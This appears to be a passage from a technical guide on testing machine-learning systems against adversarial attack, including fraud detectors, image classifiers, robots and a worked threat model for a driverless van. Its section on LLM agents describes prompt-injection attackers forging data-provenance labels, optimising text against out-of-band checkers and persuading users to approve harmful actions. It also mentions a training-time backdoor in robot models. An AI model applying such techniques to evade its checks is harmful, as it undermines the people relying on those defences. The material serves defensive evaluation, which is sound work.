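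Testers must also choose which inputs the attacks start from. Gilmer and colleagues point out that standard robustness scores average over random inputs, so they don't describe the worst case. If an attack works on 5% of fraudulent payments, a thief with one payment to make succeeds 5% of the time, but a thief who can try 100 different payments on a copy of the model will almost always find one that works. The starting inputs should also suit the attacker's goal. A test of whether borrowers can trick a lender into approving them should start from applications that the lender rejects.

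Researchers also calculate attack success rates differently. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, attack only images that the model already classifies correctly. Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022), in *ROOM*, define the success rate as one minus the model's accuracy, which includes images the model would have got wrong anyway. If a model misclassifies 10 of 100 images without an attack, and the same 10 plus 45 others under attack, the first method gives a success rate of 50% (45 of 90) and the second gives 55% (55 of 100).

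### Why a weak attack makes a system look robust

A search can miss attacks, so a measured success rate is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve with the same budget.

Guesmi and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits by projected gradient descent. The perturbation budget was always 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They varied only the number of steps and the starting point of the search, and measured how accurate the classifier remained:

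| Steps | Search starts from the original image | Search starts from random noise | Search starts from a prepared pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 76.3% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 89.5% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 47% | 13.7% |
| 40 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

A tester who stopped after two steps would report a nearly perfect model. Each step changes a pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, so two steps from the original image cover at most a fifth of the allowed change. Ten steps are enough to reach the limit, but the model was still 84.9% accurate after ten, so more steps were needed to find the right direction.

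Longer attacks can also use their allowed change inefficiently. Shirian and Vadaei compared attacks on ten image classifiers that had been hardened against attack. Each attack ran for 50 steps on the same images, with limits on the total change to the image and on the change at each point. Their method put more of the total change where the model was most sensitive, and succeeded 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points more often than the best of three standard attacks. They acknowledge that an older method designed for limits on total change did even better in a separate comparison.

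### Hardness inversion

Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a system appears more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. The system can't actually be more robust against the more powerful attacker, because that attacker could always copy the weaker one.

Suppose black-box attacks succeed on 35% of inputs and white-box attacks on 20%. Someone who knows the model's internals can ignore that knowledge and run the black-box attack, so the real white-box rate is at least 35%. The same reasoning applies if a targeted attack beats an untargeted one, since every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one. In the loan results in *FraudBench*, the more restricted attack also did better, finding more valid successes after the researchers froze the fields that a borrower can't change.

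When a stronger attack breaks fewer inputs than a weaker one, the usual cause is that the stronger attack's search got stuck. A tester can start the stronger attack from the weaker one's best result, and can count an input as broken if any permitted attack breaks it. Getting the results in the expected order proves little, because two poor attacks can easily do the same. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together found 18 published defences less robust than their inventors had reported.

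### Building an attack that knows the defence

Testing a system against a fixed attack gives the defender an unfair advantage. Gilmer and colleagues explain that any attack method that ignores the defender's model produces inputs with a pattern the defender can learn to recognise. But real attackers can change their method once the defence is in place.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that Carlini and colleagues recommend using adaptive attacks, using several kinds of attack, and checking that each has converged, meaning that more steps would no longer help. The paper then uses AutoAttack, a popular set of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks. One of the four needs no gradients, so it can expose a defence that merely hides them. AutoAttack is a sensible minimum for image classifiers, but it isn't adaptive,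 because nobody has tailored it to the particular defence.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) that faulty attack software, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets also produce false confidence. Their tool, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under identical conditions, so a tester can start from one that works well.

No comparable standard set exists for language-model agents. *Position* argues that these systems are harder to evaluate because they have no single well-defined task to secure. Nasr and colleagues compare the testing to ordinary computer security, where experts write an attack for each defence by hand. In 2025 they found that people often succeeded where automated attacks failed, and asked developers to make their defences easy for people to test. The more recent swarm attacks by Kurakin and colleagues suggest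 that a test should also include strong automated attackers.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing defences that check an agent's actions with separate software. The attacker knows the rules this software enforces, and may optimise text against it, forge the labels that record where data came from, or persuade the user to approve a harmful action. The paper leaves open whether such defences can keep attack success near zero under these conditions.

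The survey *Physical AI* reports that RoboGuard, a defence that checks a robot's plans against safety rules, cut the success rate of a set of non-adaptive attacks from 92.3% to 2.3%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 2.5% to 5.2% of the time. The survey adds that RoboGuard relies on an accurate description of the scene, so these figures don't cover an attacker who can falsify that description.

### Queries and attempts

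Attackers also have limited knowledge, queries, attempts and computing time, and the threat model should state the limit on each. A query is an input an attacker sends to learn how the system responds, and an attempt is an input that could achieve the attacker's goal. Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers often assume that the attacker can make many harmless queries before the real attempt.

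*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) models a card fraudster who can query the detector only by attempting a real fraud. The detector either accepts the payment or blocks both the payment and the card, and it reveals no score. The fraudster chooses features such as the amount, but can't change the card's fixed details and usually doesn't know its payment history. The fraudster knows how the detector computes its features but not the model's parameters.

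The attack uses reinforcement learning. It proposes values for the features it controls, receives a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if not, and adjusts its next proposal. It therefore has to learn while it steals. The table shows the average success rate on simulated payments, counted from the first fraud:

| Detector | What the fraudster controls | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
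|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | Every feature | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest | All but the customer's history | 32% | 57% | 74% |
| Random forest | Only the payment's own features | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network | Every feature | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network | All but the customer's history | 79% | 90% | 92% |
| Neural network | Only the payment's own features | 80% | 93% | 97% |

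Whether the attack in the first row is a serious threat depends on how many attempts the fraudster can make. In the first 300 frauds, the fraudster makes 45 successful payments and loses 255 cards. The averages imply that about 88% of the last 3,000 succeed. A fraudster who knows more can need far fewer attempts. One who has 1,000 genuine transactions to imitate and controls every feature gets past the random forest about 85% of the time from the start.

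The table also includes cases where giving the fraudster more control makes the attack less successful. Against the neural network, for example, the fraudster who controls every feature does worse than the one who controls only the payment's own features, although the first could in principle set the extra features to ordinary values. This is probably because more features take longer to explore. The rates therefore measure how quickly one algorithm learns, and a better algorithm could do more damage with the same number of cards.

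Lunghi and colleagues used a simplified detector and data in which half the payments were fraudulent. The detector also stayed the same for all 4,000 frauds, whereas a bank would probably update its model or investigate after blocking so many cards.

Success rates per attempt can be misleading when attackers can try again. By the formula given earlier for false road signs, an attack that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. But attempts are often not independent. If an attack always works on 1% of systems and never works on the rest, an attacker who tries it 100 times on one randomly chosen system still has only a 1% chance of success. One set of results for Claude Opus 4.5, described earlier, shows a milder form of this dependence. A success rate of 4.7% for one attempt would imply 99% within 100 independent attempts, but the reported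 figure was 63%. Dependence can also help the attacker, as when a fraudster learns from each blocked payment. A tester should therefore measure success at the number of attempts the threat model allows instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

### Computing time

An attacker who alters a live video stream has to finish each perturbation before the system processes the image. Guesmi and colleagues divide the attacker's time into an offline budget, before the image arrives, and an online budget, afterwards. Most attacks tailored to one image are designed without a limit on online time. Universal perturbations, which an attacker prepares in advance for use on any image, need no online time but work less well.

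The ROOM attack combines offline and online computation. It first attacks a set of sample images offline and picks the perturbation that most resembles the others. When a new image arrives, it starts from that perturbation and adapts it to the image. On ImageNet photographs, ROOM reached 60% success at 16 images a second, or 62.5 milliseconds an image. The conventional attack needed 1.6 seconds an image to reach the same success rate. A tester who allowed the conventional attack only 62.5 milliseconds an image would therefore underestimate an attacker who had prepared offline.

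The attack also assumes conditions that a real attacker might not meet. The attacker must know the model's parameters and anticipate what will appear, because the pattern is prepared for one pair of classes. The times include computing the result but not inserting it into the stream. However, the experiments ran on a Tesla K80, a graphics processor much slower than current ones. A time budget in milliseconds is of little use unless the threat model also states the attacker's hardware.

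### Running the whole system

The test should use the system as its owner will deploy it, because small engineering changes can alter its behaviour. *Physical AI* describes a robot controller, OpenVLA, whose developers compressed its parameters to save memory. Task success fell from 71.3% to 58.1% with one compressed version. The developers attribute the drop to slower calculations, which changed how the robot moved. Each version was run 80 times, so chance could explain part of the gap, but testing only the uncompressed model would not have revealed the problem.

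Every test setting leaves something out.

| Setting | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Cheap comparison of many attacks on identical inputs | How the system's actions change its later inputs, and whether it recovers |
| Simulation | Many repeatable runs in a closed loop, including crashes | Whatever the simulator models badly, such as sensor faults, delays or wet surfaces |
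| Hardware in a laboratory | Real sensors, electronics and timing | Normal distances, speeds, weather and other people |
| Field test | The real system in real surroundings | Situations too rare or dangerous to test, and exact repetition |

*Physical AI* shows how much the choice of test can matter. For six versions of robot-control software, errors on recorded data correlated only weakly with success on a real robot ($r=0.308$), while success in a simulation built to look like the real scene correlated strongly ($r=0.924$). These results are for normal operation. The simulation might be less reliable under attack, because an attack algorithm searches for unusual conditions and may find ones that the simulator gets wrong.

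Testers can use recorded data and simulation to find promising attacks, then check whether they work on hardware. They should also try some of the attacks that failed in simulation, since those may still work on hardware.

Physical tests can be fast. *Physical AI* describes an automated robot station that ran about 850 trials a day with three human interventions, and its results closely matched those of tests run by people. But such a station is better suited to testing a robot that opens a drawer than a car travelling at 60 km/h.

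### Performance without an attack

The tester also has to measure normal performance, which the 2026 protocol for agents compares with that of an undefended system. Suppose an undefended agent normally completes 80% of its tasks, and a defended agent completes 60% with or without an attack. The attack doesn't reduce the defended agent's performance, but the defence reduces the work completed by a quarter.

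The protocol also records how often the agent asks the user for approval and how much extra computation the defence needs. In an unattended system, each request for approval either stops the work or requires the human review that the designers had removed.

*Physical AI* advises testers to state how they count retries and human help. A robot that succeeds in 90% of its tasks after several tries is less reliable than one that succeeds in 90% on the first try. A retry can also give an attacker another chance.

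### What a few runs can show

Tests on hardware and complete simulations are often small. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is good for larger values of $n$.

| Runs, none with a successful attack | Upper limit on the attack's success rate |
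|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The stop-sign study ran each combination ten times, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Even at the 1% limit, a system that faces 1,000 attacks a day could suffer ten successful ones.

These limits apply only to the attack and conditions in the test. Thirty failures of a two-step attack provide no useful limit on the success rate of a 40-step one. The runs also have to be independent. Thirty drives past the same printed sign on the same afternoon share the light, the car and any printing fault, and may provide little more evidence than a few drives on different days. *Physical AI* recommends calculating uncertainty from the number of separate tasks, runs or sites when trials within each are alike, so that a run with 1,000 decisions counts as one run.

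If two defences are tested in 20 runs each, success rates of 60% and 70% could easily differ by chance. Reliably detecting that difference takes about 356 independent runs per defence, according to *Physical AI*. Matched runs, in which both defences face the same starting conditions, can reduce the number.

Testers should decide in advance when to stop. Someone who keeps testing until the system looks secure will overstate its security, unless they use a statistical method designed for early stopping. A tester who tries 50 attacks and picks the most successful one should measure its success rate again on new inputs, since part of its lead over the others may be luck.

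### Sweeping the budget

A test at a single budget can be misleading because it doesn't show where the system starts to fail. The car in the earlier braking example tolerates distance readings up to 5 metres too long. A test at 4 metres would produce no crashes, while a test at 6 metres would produce a crash every time.

A sweep repeats the test over a range of attacker budgets, from zero to well above what the attacker probably has. At zero, the failure rate should match the rate without an attack. Apart from random variation, the failure rate should never fall as the budget grows, because every attack allowed by a small budget is also allowed by a larger one. A fall is another case of hardness inversion. If the attacker can replace the whole input and a model still appears to resist, the attack software is probably broken. A complete system may really resist such an attack, for example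 because it has a second sensor that the attacker can't reach.

Sweeps can also show that the better defence depends on the attacker's budget. For example, one fraud detector might let through a smaller share of attacks than another when attacks cost up to 10 dollars (5% versus 15%), but a larger share when they cost up to 100 dollars (60% versus 25%).

Changing the unit of the attacker's budget can also reverse a ranking. On the price list for payment fields given earlier, a new card type costs 20 dollars, while a new device type and a new email domain cost 30 cents together. Suppose detector A fails only if the attacker changes both device and email, and detector B fails only if the attacker changes the card. Then only A is secure against an attacker who can change one field, but only B is secure against an attacker who can spend one dollar. When the conclusion depends on the unit, the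 tester has to find out what actually limits the attacker.

Shirian and Vadaei ran some attacks under two sets of limits. They did not attribute the difference in success to the extra limit on each point, because the two sets also defined the total budget differently.

Results from different studies need the same caution, because a higher percentage doesn't by itself make an attack the greater threat. *Physical AI* describes a small visual patch that reduced robots' task success by up to 100%, and a backdoor, hidden in a model during training, that made robots carry out the attacker's chosen actions 58.4% of the time. An attacker using the patch needs access to what the robot's camera sees and only has to make the robot fail. The backdoor requires access to the model's training, but it gives the attacker control over what the robot does.

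## A complete written specification

The owner of a system needs a written threat model specific enough that two testers working independently would run comparable attacks and agree on which ones succeeded.

### Twelve fields and one van

The example is a driverless delivery van. Ten times a second, a lidar scans the road and a neural network turns the scan into a distance to the nearest obstacle. A radar also measures this distance to check the result. Every value in the right-hand column is illustrative.

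| Field | What to write | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and downstream consumer | What the model decides, and what acts on it | The network estimates the distance; the brake controller brakes at 20 m or less |
| Protected property | Measurable requirements and their conditions | Safety: from up to 10 m/s on a dry road, the van stops at least 0.5 m from a stationary obstacle. Availability: it never waits more than 2 minutes for an obstacle that isn't there |
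| Entry points | Every route by which outside signals or data get in | Light into the lidar, radio waves into the radar, software updates |
| Attacker's control | What the attacker can alter | The signals reaching either sensor, from the roadside |
| Feasible set | What the attacker can produce and the system will accept | Any false distance up to 100 m, or no echo, which the lidar reports as 100 m |
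| Budget | A limit, its unit and the reason for it | 5,000 dollars of equipment. A laser spoofer and a radar spoofer cost 4,000 each, so the attacker can buy only one |
| Knowledge, attempts and time | What the attacker knows, and how often and how long they can try | The whole design, including the alarm threshold; 180 passes of the van; 10 minutes per pass |
| Detectors and response | What raises an alarm, and what happens next | An alarm if the lidar distance exceeds the radar distance by more than 2 m; the van brakes and waits until they agree |
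| Success condition | What counts as a successful attack | The van breaks either requirement in a run where it would otherwise have met it |
| Exclusions | What the specification leaves out, and why | Attacks on both sensors at once (too expensive); software updates (they have their own threat model); wet roads (they need a separate calculation) |
| Evidence | The proofs and tests behind the claim | A stopping-distance calculation; track tests of the brakes and the radar |
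| Events that force a revision | What makes the document out of date | New sensors or software, a higher speed, an unexplained stop, or both spoofers on sale for under 5,000 dollars in total |

The van has the same brakes as the car in the earlier calculation, so it can tolerate a lidar reading up to 4 metres too long before it touches the obstacle, or 3.5 metres if it must stop half a metre short. Under the specification, the attacker can make the lidar report any distance and isn't limited to an error of 3.5 metres, because spoofers have placed false points at chosen distances on one older lidar and hidden objects from newer ones.

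The radar check protects the van. If the radar is accurate to within 0.5 metres, any over-reading of more than 2.5 metres sets off the alarm and the van brakes. An over-reading of 2.5 metres or less may go unnoticed, but the van still stops at least 1.5 metres from the obstacle.

Filling in the table also reveals a failure before any testing. An attacker who projects a false obstacle can stop the van for ten minutes, five times the permitted wait. The owner can redesign the response or accept the risk, and the document should record that decision.

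The safety claim also has a weak point, because it assumes that the radar detects every obstacle. If the radar misses one in 200, an attacker who hides obstacles from the lidar would cause a crash in about one attempt in 200, when neither sensor detects the obstacle. Over 180 independent attempts, the chance of at least one crash is 59%. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, a tester would need about 10,500 independent radar trials without a miss. That many trials would be impractical with a moving van and a laser, but may be practical with the radar alone.

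### "Robust to small perturbations"

A much shorter specification might be "The braking system is robust to small perturbations." A developer could support this claim by moving every lidar point 2 centimetres at random and finding that the estimated distance hardly changes. The claim would be true in that sense, but readers couldn't learn from it how the system responds to an attacker with a laser.

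| Words | Questions they leave open |
|---|---|
| "The braking system" | Is this the network, the brake controller or the whole van? Is the radar check on? |
| "is robust" | Does the distance stay accurate, or does the van stop in time? How often may it fail? Do needless stops count? |
| "to small" | Small in centimetres, in dollars or in the chance of an alarm? Who chose the limit, and why? |
| "perturbations" | Changes to the stored scan, to the laser echoes or to the road? Do they come from random faults or from someone who knows the design and can try again? |

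The sentence also omits the van's speed, the state of the road, the tests behind the claim and the date after which nobody should rely on it.

A better version can still be short. "From speeds of up to 10 m/s on a dry road, the van stops at least 0.5 m from a stationary obstacle, whatever distances an attacker feeds to the lidar, as long as the radar detects the obstacle and measures its distance to within 0.5 m." A reader can check this claim and see that it depends on the radar.

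### Combining several budgets

An attacker who wants the van to hit something has to meet two conditions. The over-reading $e$ must be more than 3.5 metres, or the van will stop in time. It must also be no more than 2.5 metres, or the alarm will make the van brake. When an attack has to satisfy every condition, the attacker is left with the overlap of the permitted sets:

$$\{e > 3.5\}\cap\{e \le 2.5\} = \varnothing$$

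Here the overlap is empty, so no attack on the lidar alone can cause a crash as long as the radar works as specified.

Stranding the van is much easier, because the attacker can either project a false obstacle or set off the alarm. When one route is enough, the attacker can use anything in either set:

$$S_{\text{strand}} = S_{\text{obstacle}}\cup S_{\text{alarm}}$$

Closing one of these routes helps a defender little while the other stays open. A specification should put an explicit "and" or "or" between its limits, because an extra condition can only reduce the attacker's options and an extra route can only add to them.

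The tester has to compare the total cost of a combined attack with the budget, because several parts of the attack draw on the same funds. Each spoofer is within the 5,000-dollar budget, but the two together cost 8,000 dollars.

A single total score hides the differences between individual attack routes. Suppose one van has five possible routes, one that always works and four that never do, and another van has five that each work 20% of the time. Both average 20%. An attacker who picks the best route succeeds every time against the first van and 20% of the time against the second. Trying all five routes on the second van raises the attacker's chance of success to only 67%, if the routes are independent.

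Multiplying scores can also fail. An analyst might rate a large over-reading as 90% feasible and avoiding the alarm as 90% feasible, then multiply the two to get 81%. The true figure for the crash attack is zero, because no single reading can do both.

### What official frameworks ask for

Four official or widely used frameworks cover parts of such a specification. None of them sets a numerical budget for the attacker.

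| Framework | Fields it mainly helps with | What the owner still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 edition | Protected property, attacker's control, knowledge | Feasible set, budget, success condition |
| MITRE ATLAS | Entry points, attacker's methods | How far a method could go against this system |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Protected property, entry points, attacker's resources, treatment of risks | Limits in physical units |
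| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Protected property, detectors and response | What level of protection is "appropriate" |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary NIST guide, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. This is reasonable for a general taxonomy, but readers cannot copy a risk budget from it.

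The taxonomy gives each kind of attack a code, which helps teams use the same names. The codes fit the van's safety requirement better than its availability requirement. A false distance is an evasion attack, which the index lists as an integrity violation. For predictive AI, the index lists only poisoning attacks and attacks that waste energy or time as availability violations. A false obstacle that strands the van therefore counts as an integrity violation, even though the owner loses availability. NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues has listed an error on one of the index pages since June 2025, so anyone who copies the codes should look for a corrected edition.

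MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of methods that attackers have used, or researchers have demonstrated, against AI systems. It helps a system's owner find entry points they have overlooked. An entry can describe how to deceive a sensor, but the owner still has to work out how many metres of error the attack could cause.

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, comes closest to a full specification. In outline, manufacturers following it identify what needs protection, trace possible attack paths, rate each one's impact and feasibility, and decide what to do about the risk. A feasibility rating can reflect the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment. The rating is a category such as "low" or "high", so two engineers could agree on it and still test very different false distances.

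### Article 15 and its dates

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, but its wording is general. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, their protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, poisoned training data and other attacks. The article sets no number and does not address the attacker's knowledge or resources. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so more precise figures may come later.

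The article also places errors and faults under robustness, and deliberate manipulation by unauthorised third parties under cybersecurity. Dirt on the van's lidar and a roadside laser could produce the same false distance, so the specification should cover both even if different paragraphs of the law apply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

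A law of July 2026 postponed the requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these dates:

| System | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
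| Safety components and products under Section A of Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Products under Section B of Annex I, such as motor vehicles | Not directly |

A lender's credit model will therefore have to comply before any vehicle does. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This is another reason to record which changes force a revision.

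If regulators approve the van as an ordinary motor vehicle, it falls in the last row. Under the European Commission's *Article 107*, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes further rules on AI safety components for such vehicles, but the article sets no deadline for those rules. A small delivery robot that counts as machinery would also fall under Section B, because the 2026 law moved machinery there, but that law requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

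### FRAME

Writing a specification for every possible attack would take too long, so owners need a way to decide which to examine first. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) try to automate that choice in *FRAME*. Someone who knows the system answers a questionnaire about its design, the harm that different failures would cause, and the access one kind of attacker would have. Software then gives each attack on a fixed list a score from 0 to 10.

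For each attack, FRAME multiplies the scores of all the conditions that the attacker needs. It rescales the result and multiplies it by a success rate from published research. It does this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, then combines the two likelihoods:

$$L = 1-(1-L_{\text{digital}})(1-L_{\text{physical}})$$

Likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.2, for example, combine to 0.44. The final score is this likelihood times the impact on the system, scaled to 10. Unlike a simple average, FRAME thus distinguishes conditions that must all hold from routes where any one is enough. Multiplication can still give a positive score to an impossible attack, so Shapira and colleagues add rules that set some scores to zero. A white-box attack, for instance, gets zero if the attacker can see only the model's decisions.

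The evaluation of FRAME covered six real systems, including a malware filter for email and a model that ranks product reviews for an online shop. For the review-ranking model, the top threat was an attacker who keeps rewriting a review and watches where it appears in the list. This threat scored 5.984, while the highest-ranked attack on availability scored 2.849. Three experts gave the framework an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across the six systems, and the people who worked on the systems agreed with its rankings.

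I expect a plausible list would do well in such a test even if it wasn't the best one, because the experts saw FRAME's answers before judging them and then scored them as a group.

 A stronger test would have the experts write their own rankings first and then compare the two.

The published success rates also have weaknesses. A language model extracted them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Only 4% of the records concern availability, so they provide little evidence about an attack that strands a van. Many papers also report only component-level success, which poorly predicted whether the car would cross the line in the stop-sign study.

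The rescaling makes scores hard to compare between systems. FRAME takes the logarithm of each feasibility score, then stretches the results so that the most feasible attack on a system gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. If a new safeguard made every attack ten times less feasible, the rescaled values would barely change, provided none was close to impossible. The scores can help rank threats to one system, but they are poor evidence that one system is safer than another.

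The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring software may detect a large number. When a system contains several models, FRAME also ranks the threats to each one separately. A merged list of those threats would not show that the van's radar check blocks an attack on its lidar.

Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after a defender retrains the model on adversarial examples. They multiply the old score by the attack's success rate against retrained models, so a rate of 30% reduces a score of 5.984 to 1.795. But the old score already includes the success rate from before retraining. If that rate was 80%, replacing it with 30% should give about 2.24. Under their method, retraining that left the rate at 80% would still cut the score by a fifth.
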